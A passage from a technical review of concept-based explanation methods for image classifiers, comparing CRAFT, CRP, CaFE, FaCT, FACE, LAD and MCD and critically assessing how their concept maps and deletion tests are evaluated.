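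Anyone who reports a CRAFT map should therefore say how they made it. A map from Xplique's default function probably shows where the coefficients are high, not the result of differentiating a coefficient with respect to the pixels.

By default, Xplique shows the five most important concepts and, for each, only the values above the 90th percentile of its map, which leaves about five cells on a 7 by 7 grid. Even if grass fills half of a photo, the overlay marks only the strongest tenth of the map. A concept that is faint everywhere can cover as much of the photo as a strong one, so the coloured area is a poor guide to how much of the concept the photo contains.

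### Concept Relevance Propagation

CRAFT's maps start from a concept's coefficient and don't involve the class. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from the class score and produces contribution maps (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*). CRP treats each filter of a convolutional layer as a concept, so it needs no factorisation.

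CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. In the basic form of that method, if neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j, and these contributions add up to zⱼ, then neuron i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × Rⱼ

from neuron j's relevance Rⱼ. CRP adds one step. At the layer of interest, it sets the relevance of every filter to zero except the chosen one, and then continues to the pixels as usual.

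If the three numbers in the activation (4, 3, 5) now stand for three filters and the head's weights are (1, 0, 1), the logit is 9 and the filters receive relevances of 4, 0 and 5. The second filter is active but has no relevance because its weight is 0. To map the third filter, CRP discards the 4 and keeps the 5. If two neurons in the layer below contributed 8 and −3 to that filter's activation, they receive relevances of 8 and −3. The total is still 5, and under the basic rule it stays 5 down to the pixels. The sum over the whole map is therefore the filter's contribution to the logit, and the sum over one region is the part of that contribution that comes from the region.

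The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 50 and −49. Practical versions of relevance propagation modify the rule to limit this, so the map depends partly on which version the analyst chooses.

Achtibat and colleagues show that a concept can be present in an image without contributing to the score for a given class. They examined four filters of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photo of a remote control, all four were active over similar areas, so maps of their activations would look much alike. But for the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance, the filter for rectangular keyboard keys received negative relevance, and the fourth received none. For the class "laptop", the signs were almost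 reversed. The fourth filter mattered for a different class, "typewriter keyboard".

Analysts usually find out what a filter stands for through activation maximisation, which collects the images that activate the filter most. Relevance maximisation instead collects the images in which the filter contributes most to the score of a class, so the same filter can have different examples for different classes.

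This was useful for a photo of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The images with the highest activations suggested that the filters responding to the watermark detect white strokes. The images with the highest relevance were more specific and showed white strokes in written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another. The filters helped the network but weren't decisive, so the network must also have used features of the safe.

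They then looked for other classes in which one of the filters, number 361, had high relevance. It responded to similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, which suggests that the network had learned to use watermarks for many classes. But the filter also contributed to "puma" through the animal's whiskers and to "spiderweb" through the threads of the web. Deleting the filter to stop the network from using watermarks could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas.

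Examples selected by relevance show how the network uses a filter for a class, but they leave out images that activate the filter without affecting the class score. The filter may then look more specialised than it is. Looking at examples selected by activation as well avoids this.

CRP can also trace a filter's relevance to filters in earlier layers. In a photo of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the relevance of a filter for "animal on branch" came partly from filters for horizontal wood and partly from filters for colourful feathers. Unlike CRAFT's recursion, which also breaks a concept into simpler parts but works on a collection of crops, CRP shows which parts mattered for one prediction.

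Using filters as concepts avoids the error of approximating the activation with a small dictionary. But a filter may respond to several features, as filter 361 does to lettering, whiskers and webs. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that several filters often encode a concept together. CRP can follow a group of filters at once, but someone first has to choose which filters to include.

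## Do the highlighted pixels really produce the concept?

An enlarged grid of coefficients can mark the wrong pixels, because each cell also responds to its surroundings. In a convolutional network, the pixels that can affect a cell form its receptive field, which widens with every layer and often covers the entire photo by a late layer. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, cite evidence that most of the influence comes from a much smaller area and fades towards its edges roughly like a bell curve. A cell over the grass therefore depends mainly on the grass and whatever stands next to it. But this general pattern doesn't show how much the cow contributed to the "grass" coefficient in a particular photo.

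### How attention separates a concept from its cause

A vision transformer has no such limit on distance within the photo, because every layer uses a step called attention to give each patch a weighted average of values computed from all the patches.

Suppose one patch shows pills spilled on a floor and another shows bare floor, and their values for some concept are 4 and 0. A simplified layer replaces each value with a weighted average of the two. If the average for the bare patch gives the pill patch a weight of 0.9 and the bare patch 0.1, the bare patch's new value is 3.6. If the average for the pill patch weights both equally, its new value is 2. The concept is now strongest on the bare floor, although the whole 3.6 came from the pills. Real layers compute several such averages and add them to what each patch already contained. The floor's own pixels can also matter, because they help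 to set the weights.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a concept that behaves much like this. They trained an SAE on each layer of ViT-L/14, a large CLIP transformer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet photos. One concept, which they call "despair", peaked on a patch of background floor. To find out what produced it, they used a method called CaFE:

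1. Take the patch where the concept is strongest and treat its coefficient as the output to explain.
2. Propagate relevance backward through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer. CaFE does this with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.
3. Stop at the input, where every patch of the photo receives a score for its share in the coefficient.

For "despair", the high scores fell on spilled pills elsewhere in the photo. Han and colleagues report that the concept appears only when the pills occur with a frowning face. A "roaring face" concept likewise needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

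In their 2026 paper, Han and colleagues also describe a concept they call "three". Its strongest patches lie in seemingly arbitrary places, but the traced scores mark three round objects in one photo, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The examples are striking, but the name is still a guess from a few pictures. Adding another dog to the second photo and recomputing the concept's coefficient would test whether the name fits.

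Han and colleagues checked how common such concepts are by looking through the first 100 concepts of each layer and flagging those whose strongest patches didn't match the CaFE map. They flagged few before layer 9, and all of those belonged to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and has no location. The share peaked at layer 22, where they flagged about 14% of the concepts.

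That figure is rough because it depends on a judgement that Han and colleagues call subjective, and it assumes the CaFE map is correct. The first 100 concepts may also be unusual, because the team used a Matryoshka SAE, which trains the concepts at the start of the dictionary to rebuild the activation without the rest. As a result, these concepts tend to be broad, and broad concepts may be the most likely to depend on the whole scene.

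### What patches on a blank canvas can prove

To check the maps, Han and colleagues pasted patches from the photo into a blank image, starting with those that CaFE scored highest, and recorded how quickly the concept's coefficient recovered. Then they repeated the test with the patches ordered by how active the concept was on each. The coefficient recovered faster with CaFE's order across the layers, with a modest gain even for concepts that are active where one would expect. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they tried inside CaFE.

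CaFE is short for "Causal Feature Explanation", and the word "causal" has some basis, because pasting a patch is an intervention. The test shows that certain patches can produce the concept on an otherwise blank image. Whether they produced it in the photo is a different matter. A few patches on a blank canvas look like nothing in CLIP's training data, which is the same problem that ACE had with its grey filling. The attention weights also change when most of the patches are blank.

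Insertion also doesn't show that a patch was necessary. Testing that would require removing the pills from the original photo and checking whether "despair" disappeared. If the concept needs both pills and a frown, pasting in the pills alone may have no effect, even though they are half of the cause. The result is good evidence that activation maps can mislead, but weaker evidence that CaFE's maps are right.

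Kim, Han and Kwak make more careful claims in their 2026 paper. They renamed the method "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", a name that fits the evidence better, and they describe insertion as a "proxy" for whether the patches are sufficient.

A more realistic intervention would replace part of the photo with the same part of a matching image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends this approach for its own task. For "despair", one could photograph the same scene with and without pills and swap only the region where the pills appear. The paper also warns that the usual heatmap tests are sensitive to imperceptible changes in the input and to arbitrary design choices, which makes their rankings of attribution methods untrustworthy. AttnLRP's narrow lead over second-placed Integrated Gradients may therefore not mean much.

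### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and redrew the heatmap. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that passes only positive signals backward, failed the check because its maps barely changed when they randomized the later layers.

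Fel and colleagues ran a version of this check on CRAFT. They gave a ResNet50V2 random weights and extracted the three most relevant concepts for "chain saw". The new concepts looked very different from those of a trained network and mostly grouped crops by colour. Fel and colleagues concluded that CRAFT passes, but they tested only one class and examined the concepts, not the concept maps. To test the maps, one could keep the dictionary fixed, randomise the encoder one layer at a time, and see whether the map for the saw's blade changes. Passing that test would still be weak evidence that the maps are accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and mark the wrong pixels.

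### Comparing maps with human outlines

Researchers also compare maps with outlines people drew around objects. A good match is reassuring, but a map can match well without reflecting what the network used. For example, photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that always marked the middle would do fairly well.

A heatmap method can be better at locating objects but less faithful to the network. Kim, Han and Kwak tested heatmaps for a VGG16 network on 752 ImageNet photos with outlined objects. The highest point of the guided-backpropagation map fell on the right object in 89% of the photos, compared with 79% for plain gradient saliency. But guided backpropagation scored only 0.022 on their measure of fidelity to the network, compared with 0.093 for plain saliency.

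A poor match between a map and its concept label is just as hard to interpret. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents maps for concept bottleneck models trained on bird images. The map for "grey leg" covered the whole body of a nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area around the leg. The maps may be wrong, but the model's "grey leg" score may also depend on the whole bird. In that case the map would be accurate, and "grey leg" would be the wrong name for what the score measures.

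*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a case where the second explanation is more likely. Its maps divide a concept's score among the positions in a layer's grid, so that the parts add up exactly to the score. For one "building" vector, the map highlighted much of the upper-left corner of the photo, possibly because the vector responds to sky. Since the division is exact, those positions contribute to the score, so the vector seems to be at fault. However, the map can't show which pixels produced the activation at those positions, because it only divides the score among grid positions.

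*The SuperActivator Mechanism*, by Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), uses human outlines to test a change in what the map explains. Goldberg and colleagues first observe that concept coefficients are noisy. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct had high coefficients for both "animal" and "person" on the dog. In OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the patches that contained a concept had higher coefficients than 98% of the patches from images without it, even at the best layer. The few patches with the highest coefficients, which they call SuperActivators, were much more reliable.

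They attribute the pattern to attention. Suppose an attention step responds to a concept and also adds to it. A patch's coefficient sᵢ then changes to

sᵢ + λ(αᵢ₁s₁ + αᵢ₂s₂ + …),

where λ is the strength of the step and the weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), for some positive γ. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.25, take ten patches with coefficients of 2, 1 and eight zeros. After one step they have about 2.57, 1.42 and eight times 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.15, slightly more than the gap below them, which has grown to 1.12. Over several layers, the strongest patches pull away from the rest, until attention concentrates on the extremes and the relative differences shrink again. The same step gives the eight empty patches a coefficient of 0.30, all of which comes from elsewhere in the image.

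Analysts usually locate a concept by finding which pixels make the image's patches more similar to the concept vector. Goldberg and colleagues replaced the concept vector with the average of the SuperActivators in that image. They compared the two on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with outlined objects, using nine attribution methods. They scored each map by F1, which is high only if the map covers most of the outlined area and little else. F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 with the concept vector, and the local average matched or improved it for all nine methods. In one photo, the concept vector's map for "person" spread over jars and pans, while the local average's map stayed mostly on the person. The local average also matched or improved F1 for all nine methods on PERSUADE, a collection of essays with labelled passages, where the concept vector had scored between 0.25 and 0.40.

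The local target also gave better insertion and deletion scores with every method. These scores are harder to compare than F1 scores because they measure similarity to the target, and the two maps have different targets. The local target is an average of the photo's own patches, so it will resemble that photo. Goldberg and colleagues also tested only images that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, and they used labelled images to decide which patches qualified as SuperActivators. An analyst who has just extracted an unnamed concept with CRAFT doesn't have those labels.

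Goldberg and colleagues' finding is compatible with CaFE's. A high coefficient on bare floor can be strong evidence that an image contains "despair", even if it poorly indicates where in the image the concept comes from. Goldberg and colleagues use the strongest patches to define the concept, then run an attribution method to locate it.

### Contributions that add up exactly

All of these methods estimate pixel contributions in networks that were not designed for this. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed their network, FaCT, so that the contributions add up exactly to the concept's coefficient. FaCT uses B-cos layers instead of ordinary ones and an SAE without offsets.

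For an input x, a B-cos unit with a weight vector q of length 1 computes

(q · x) × |cos(q, x)|^(B−1),

where cos(q, x) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and B is a fixed number above 1. The second factor shrinks the output if x points in a different direction from q. With B = 2, q = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 4), the first factor is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. Multiplying x by the fixed weights 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.768, 0.576) gives the same result. Each of the two inputs therefore contributes 2.304, and together they make 4.608.

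For any one image, a B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights and adds no constant term, though the table differs from image to image. The pixel contributions can then be calculated in three steps.

1. Multiplying the tables of all the layers before the cut gives a single table G(x), so the encoder computes g(x) = G(x)x.
2. The SAE computes u = ReLU(V g(x)). The ReLU multiplies positive entries by 1 and negative ones by 0. If D(x) is the table that holds these ones and zeros, u = D(x)V G(x)x.
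3. D(x)V G(x) is itself a table, M(x). The coefficient of concept i is therefore a sum with one term for each colour value in the image:

   uᵢ = Mᵢ₁(x)x₁ + Mᵢ₂(x)x₂ + …

FaCT does this at every position of the feature maps and adds up the results. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had to remove the SAE's offsets because a constant can't be attributed to any pixel.

In FaCT, the head receives only the activation that the SAE has rebuilt, so the logit computed from that activation is always the network's own. With CRAFT, the two logits can differ. Adding the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, in convolutional networks and a transformer, compared with the same B-cos networks without an SAE. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. Because the B-cos layers and the SAE are part of the network, FaCT can explain only its own predictions, not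 those of an ordinary ResNet50 already in use.

The pixel contributions in FaCT's map add up exactly to the coefficient, but they would also add up if every pixel were given an equal share. The better argument for the map is that it uses the weights the network applied to this image. Because those weights depend on the image, a pixel's contribution is not the amount by which the coefficient would fall without it. In the example, the first input contributes 2.304, but setting it to 0 lowers the output by 3.168, from 4.608 to 1.44.

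An exact map also doesn't make a concept understandable, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge. At earlier layers, a few of FaCT's concepts were present in every image, so even an accurate map of them may tell the reader little. The team suspects that these concepts encode an average activation.

The same derivation gives exact contribution maps for a class's logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no clear visual difference between these and the ordinary concept maps in FaCT, so they displayed only the concept maps. The two kinds of map can differ greatly in other networks, as CRP's remote control example shows.

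### Do the maps mark similar things in different images?

If a concept stands for one visual feature, its map should mark similar-looking things across images. Hand-drawn outlines are a poor test of this because they cover only the parts that someone chose to annotate. FaCT had concepts for a ship's mast and for the blaze on a dog's face, which annotators had left unlabeled or divided differently. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore introduced the C²-score, which uses features from DINOv2 instead of outlines.

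1. DINOv2 computes features for the image, and a second network enlarges them until every pixel has its own feature vector.
2. For each image, the score averages these vectors, weighting every pixel by its share of the concept map.
3. It compares the averages from different images by their cosine similarity, giving more weight to images where the concept is strong.
4. It subtracts the similarity that random maps would produce.

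The last step matters when comparing FaCT with methods such as CRAFT, which extract separate concepts for each class. Random maps had a similarity of almost zero across all of ImageNet, but about 0.40 within a single class, because photos of the same class look alike wherever the map falls.

On the last block of a ResNet50, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for individual filters of the B-cos network. They also scored higher than CRAFT's concepts, for which the FaCT paper used the enlarged grid of coefficients as the concept map, describing this as the original CRAFT paper's practice. The C²-score agrees to some extent with human judgement, since it correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants in FaCT's user study.

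A high C²-score shows that DINOv2 represents the marked pixels similarly, not that those pixels produced the concept. If pills and frowns always appeared on the same kind of floor, a map that wrongly marked the floor would score well. And a correct map for the concept "three" might score badly, because three balls look nothing like two dogs and a person.

The same caution applies to CFM, or "Concept Foundation Model", which skips the attribution step. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE with 8,192 concepts on the patches of a CLIP transformer and uses the coefficients as the concept map. Because CLIP's patch features are noisy, it first blends each patch with others that look similar according to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

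The resulting maps match objects well. When Wittenmayer and colleagues compared each annotated part with the concept that fitted it best, their overlap averaged about 44% of their combined area on both datasets. CFM's C²-score was 0.465, compared with about 0.30 for two earlier methods that also locate their concepts. The score fell to 0.418 when they doubled the dictionary size and rose to 0.488 when they halved it.

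CFM has an advantage on this score, however, because it uses DINO to guide the blending, and the score is computed with DINO's successor. Human ratings are a more independent test. In an online survey covering about 1,000 concepts, participants rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent.

These results don't show that a patch's coefficient comes from that patch's own pixels. CFM takes its features from CLIP's final layer, after attention has mixed information across the whole image, and blending then mixes the features of similar patches again. Blending may also partly explain why the highlighted regions fit objects well, much as grouping pixels of similar colour gave Collins and colleagues sharper outlines. A direct test would be to cover the highlighted patches, run the image through CLIP again and measure how far the coefficient falls.

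## Do the concepts capture what the network uses to decide?

Even a perfect concept map doesn't show whether the network's answer depends on a concept, only which pixels produced it. NMF fits its concepts to rebuild the activations. A rebuilt activation can be very close to the original and still lead to a different answer, because the head may put a large weight on the small part that the concepts don't capture.

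Suppose a photo has the activation (6, 4, 0.5), and the head computes the logits a₁ + 8a₃ for "train" and 2a₂ for "bus". The logits are 10 and 8, so the network predicts "train" with a probability of 88%. A dictionary that covers only the first two numbers rebuilds the activation as (6, 4, 0). This loses less than 0.5% of the activation's squared length, but it changes the logits to 6 and 8 and the prediction to "bus". Another dictionary might return (5, 3, 0.5), which keeps the prediction "train", but NMF would select the first dictionary because its squared error is one-eighth as large.

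### FACE: fitting the predictions too

Bhusal and colleagues designed FACE to avoid this problem. It minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q),

where p contains the network's class probabilities for the real activations and q those for the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c),

summed over the classes c. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the example, it is 1.52 for the reconstruction that changes the answer and 0.04 for the other, so FACE would prefer the second once λ exceeds about 0.6. The head takes part in the fitting, but its weights stay fixed.

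Bhusal and colleagues also offer a guarantee, based on Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p_c − q_c| ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q)).

If the KL divergence is small, the probabilities can't have changed much. But the inequality doesn't ensure that fitting makes the divergence small, and it holds for any reconstruction, including CRAFT's.

To show that the problem occurs in practice, the team took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with each method's reconstructions. In the COCO class "train", only 40% of the images kept their label with CRAFT. With FACE, every image in every class did. All three methods preserved the label for "English springer", but CRAFT and ICE changed the probabilities considerably.

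The main comparison on ImageNet covered 10,000 images from ten classes, with 25 concepts per class. These are the results for ResNet-34.

| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Concept deletion (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

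FACE has a much better deletion score than CRAFT, but its KL divergence is only slightly lower. Pinsker's bound on the change in probabilities falls from 0.69 to 0.66, where the maximum possible change is 2. On CelebA, a collection of face photos, the divergence fell much more, from 0.110 to 0.021, but the deletion score rose only from 0.604 to 0.635. If closer agreement with the predictions improved the deletion score, the larger drop in divergence should have come with the larger gain in deletion score.

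The penalty may not be responsible for the gain on ImageNet. As noted earlier, it probably did very little at λ = 10⁻⁵, the weight Bhusal and colleagues favour there. Raising λ increased the divergence from 0.302 to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. A heavier penalty on the divergence should reduce it, so the solver was probably not finding good solutions at those higher weights.

The deletion score depends heavily on the solver's starting point. For the class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues got a score of 0.39 when the solver started from random tables and 0.92 when it started from tables computed from the activations by a standard method called NNDSVD. That gap is bigger than the one between ICE and FACE in the table. A fair test of the penalty would therefore run the same solver from the same starting point with λ set to zero.

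### What a deletion score measures

One can also object that the tests are close to what FACE optimises. Insertion and deletion both measure accuracy on rebuilt activations, and FACE fits its concepts to preserve the predictions on those activations. A poor reconstruction lowers a method's deletion score however well the method ranks its concepts. If the network classifies only 40% of the images correctly from a method's full reconstruction, its accuracy can fall by at most 40 points during deletion.

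More basically, a dictionary can score well without explaining much. Suppose the first concept vector is the average activation of all train photos, and the other 24 describe small departures from that average. Removing the first concept would destroy the prediction, and restoring it alone would bring "train" back. Both scores would be close to their maximum, but the explanation would only be that the network recognises trains by whatever train photos have in common. FACE's importance scores are the most concentrated on a few concepts, followed by CRAFT's and then ICE's, and their deletion scores are in the same order.

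The scores also don't show whether people can understand the concepts. For photos of rabbits, CRAFT ranked a concept that looks like the head first, while FACE ranked one that looks like body fur first. Bhusal and colleagues consider FACE's answer closer to what the network uses. They acknowledge that they ran no study with people and that it is unknown whether the penalty makes the concepts easier or harder to understand. One could test the disagreement by editing the fur or the head in the photos and comparing how far the "rabbit" logit falls.

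The prediction that FaCT explains is the model's actual prediction. As mentioned earlier, its built-in contributions did better than gradients and Sobol indices. That result comes from a deletion test in which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ranked the same concepts in all three ways, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes.

However, the contributions were compared with weak alternatives. FaCT's dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, so the team had to limit computation by using only four starting masks for the Sobol indices, compared with CRAFT's 32. Even four masks required more than 32,000 runs of the head per image, and each index was based on only a few comparisons, so the estimates were probably noisy. The gradient is a weak alternative because it doesn't take the coefficients into account.

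At an early layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to the few concepts that are present in every image. The network fails without these concepts, but they can't explain why it chose one class over another. When the team repeated the test but kept those concepts in, the sudden collapse disappeared. The built-in contributions still gave the steepest decline in accuracy, so their advantage didn't depend on those concepts.

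Explaining why a network chose one class over another requires comparing their logits. FaCT classified one photo of a basketball game as volleyball. Concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues interpret as a ball, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both logits. Two other concepts each contributed to only one logit, one to basketball and the other to volleyball. A concept that adds 2 to both logits doesn't affect the choice between them, even though deleting it lowers the winning logit. CRAFT makes this comparison harder because it learns a separate dictionary of concepts for each class. On the same photo, it found what seems to be the sports-hall floor twice, once for each sport, with nothing to link the two concepts.

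### LAD: choosing the names first

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents LAD, a method that starts with concept names and looks for the vectors that fit them. The usual order is to extract the vectors first and then label them.

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
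2. LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the photo, usually 7 by 7. CLIP scores how well each circled photo matches each phrase.
3. These scores become the coefficient table U, which stays fixed. LAD solves only for the concept vectors W that best rebuild the network's activations at those positions.
4. For a new photo, LAD keeps W and solves for the coefficients as ICE does, without using CLIP.

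LAD gives the name "pointy ears" to the vector that best fits the activations where CLIP found pointy ears. The name is still a hypothesis about the vector, but LAD assigns it before anyone looks at the crops.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, a far broader test than FACE's ten classes.

| Method | Labels kept | Concept insertion | Concept deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
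| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The first column shows that CRAFT's reconstruction usually preserves the label, so FACE's "train" example, where it lost the label on 60% of the images, is an extreme case. The column also partly answers the objection about deletion scores, since a loss of 2.4% of the labels can't account for the gap of 0.131 between CRAFT and FACE. But FACE doesn't always preserve the label either. On MobileNetV3-Large, a small network, FACE kept only 85.6% of the labels and CRAFT 83.9%, while LAD kept 99.9%.

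Akash and colleagues argue that language steers LAD towards directions that the classifier uses. When they let the coefficients vary freely, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF, all the labels remained but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The fixed coefficients clearly improve the score, but it is less clear that their meaning contributes, because CRAFT and FACE reach high deletion scores without any language. If CLIP's scores vary little from one position to the next, they may only push the vectors towards the average activation of the class, which would score well on a deletion test anyway. Running LAD on cat photos with phrases meant for guitars would help separate the two explanations.

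Results outside ordinary photographs were mixed. LAD had the best deletion score on retinal images, 0.954. It also had the best score on photos of skin lesions, but this was only 0.418. The named concepts for skin lesions mostly marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin rather than the interior, which a dermatologist would examine. Akash and colleagues conclude that removing these concepts left the important evidence intact. But the rebuilt activation contains only the 25 concepts, so any evidence that survived a deletion must have been in concepts that LAD ranked lower. The ranking may have been poor, or several concepts may have carried the same evidence.

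LAD also failed on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It kept 98% of the labels and scored 0.98 on insertion, but only 0.02 on deletion. The network's head reads the class token, which LAD leaves unchanged, so removing concepts from the patches hardly affects the prediction. The high insertion score is equally uninformative, because the class token already contains the information needed for the prediction before any concept is restored. The concept maps were also poor, with "large ears" covering an elephant's whole head and "cold blooded" marking the rock and water around a crocodile.

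### Counting what the concepts leave out

FACE is designed to prevent the lost part of the activation from affecting the prediction. *Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben et al., 2023) instead keeps that part and reports how much it contributes. It also lets a concept have more than one direction. For example, a wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen at an angle may activate a network differently, so representing both may take a plane in activation space rather than a single vector.

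MCD takes the activation at every grid position of the photos and groups vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane. Within each group, PCA finds the main directions, and these define the concept. All directions perpendicular to every concept form one more subspace, the orthogonal complement, for whatever is left over. An activation then splits exactly into

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵣ + a⊥,

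with one part per concept and a remainder a⊥. If the head is linear with weights c, the logit splits in the same way, apart from the head's constant:

c · a = c · a₁ + c · a₂ + … + c · aᵣ + c · a⊥.

This is the completeness relation. In the train example, suppose the only concept is the plane of the first two numbers. The activation (6, 4, 0.5) splits into (6, 4, 0) and a remainder of (0, 0, 0.5). The concept contributes 6 to the "train" logit and the remainder contributes 4. The explanation therefore leaves out 40% of the logit, even though the remainder is less than 0.5% of the activation's squared length.

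With MCD, the analyst can run the same check on a whole class by splitting the head's weights instead of an activation. The weights for "train" are (1, 0, 8), which lie almost entirely outside the concept, so the analyst can spot a possible problem before looking at any photo.

The relation is exact, but it would also hold if a single concept spanned the entire activation space. That concept would leave no remainder, but the explanation would be useless. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues compared MCD with ACE and with HU-MCD, their successor to MCD, and found that MCD's actual concepts were hard to tell apart.

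HU-MCD, from 2025, keeps the subspaces and the completeness relation but replaces the grid positions with image segments from SAM. It uses the input masking described earlier instead of ACE's grey filling. The task for the study's 41 participants was similar to the one in the ICE study, where people matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, but here they could choose up to three or none.

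| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the region to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but were only moderately better at matching them than the 20% expected from guessing, because the concepts for a class resembled one another. HU-MCD and MCD satisfy the same completeness relation, so the difference in participants' results must come from how the methods form concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute it to SAM, whose training on outlines drawn by people makes its segments easy to recognise. HU-MCD also found a concept showing human hands for the class "tailed frog", which suggests that people are often holding the frogs in the training photos.

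In their deletion test, Grobrügge and colleagues covered segments in the photo itself, in order of importance, and reran the whole network. On 500 photos, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. However, they left out the segments that best fitted the orthogonal complement, assuming these carried little meaning. The train example shows why that assumption is risky. The exact accounting of contributions also works only if every step after the chosen layer is linear, which rules out most earlier layers.

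### Activations that the head never met

All these deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion, because removing a concept can produce an activation unlike that of any real photo. The head wasn't trained on such activations and may not respond sensibly to them. A fall in the output could therefore mean that the concept was important, or only that the activation was unusual.

The extreme case is the end of a deletion curve, where every concept has been removed and the activation is all zeros, as if no feature had responded to the image. A linear head then returns only its constants, so it predicts the same class for every image. With 1,000 classes, that prediction is almost always wrong and accuracy drops close to zero. FACE's test on CelebA had only four classes, and accuracy on the class predicted by default must return to 100% once all the concepts are gone. Bhusal and colleagues attribute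 the low deletion scores on CelebA to the simplicity of the task, but this default prediction probably lowers them too.

Researchers faced the same problem earlier when they deleted pixels from images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes methods that try to solve it. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, so that they are no longer unusual. ROAD instead fills in the missing pixels, because the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. An analyst could copy ROAR by retraining the head on activations that lack a concept, which would take little compute for a linear head. But the new head might learn to rely on other evidence, in which case the result would describe the new head rather than the original.

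A simple control is to remove random concepts as well. In an ImageNet test of a concept bottleneck model, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 12.87% accuracy after removing each image's three most important concepts, and 47.80% after removing three random concepts that also supported the prediction. Because both removals disturb the activation, the 35-point gap is better evidence for the ranking than the 12.87% alone. The control isn't perfect, since removing an important concept may also move the activation further from those the head was trained on.

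*Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, transplants concepts between images instead of setting them to zero. It splits each activation into a base that is neutral towards every concept and a set of concept coefficients, then combines one image's base with another's coefficients. The detectors' predictions reliably followed the coefficients. The coefficients all come from one image, so they are known to occur together, although the base may not suit them.

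A similar transplant would expose the faulty dictionary in the train example. Suppose a photo of a bus has the activation (5, 4, 0), which gives logits of 5 for "train" and 8 for "bus". The dictionary covers only the first two numbers, so giving this photo the train's coefficients changes the activation to (6, 4, 0). The logits become 6 and 8, and the network still answers "bus". The transplant doesn't change the prediction because the dictionary missed the part of the activation that made the network answer "train". The test checks all the coefficients together, so a success wouldn't show which concept mattered.

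The most natural intervention is to change the photo itself. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses a generative model to edit a concept out of an image and measures how far the class probability falls. The network then processes a complete picture, without grey squares or zeroed coefficients. But the generator may also change other things in the picture, and it must be told what to remove. If an analyst has misnamed a CRAFT concept, the edit tests a different concept.

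## Do the same concepts return when the extraction is repeated?

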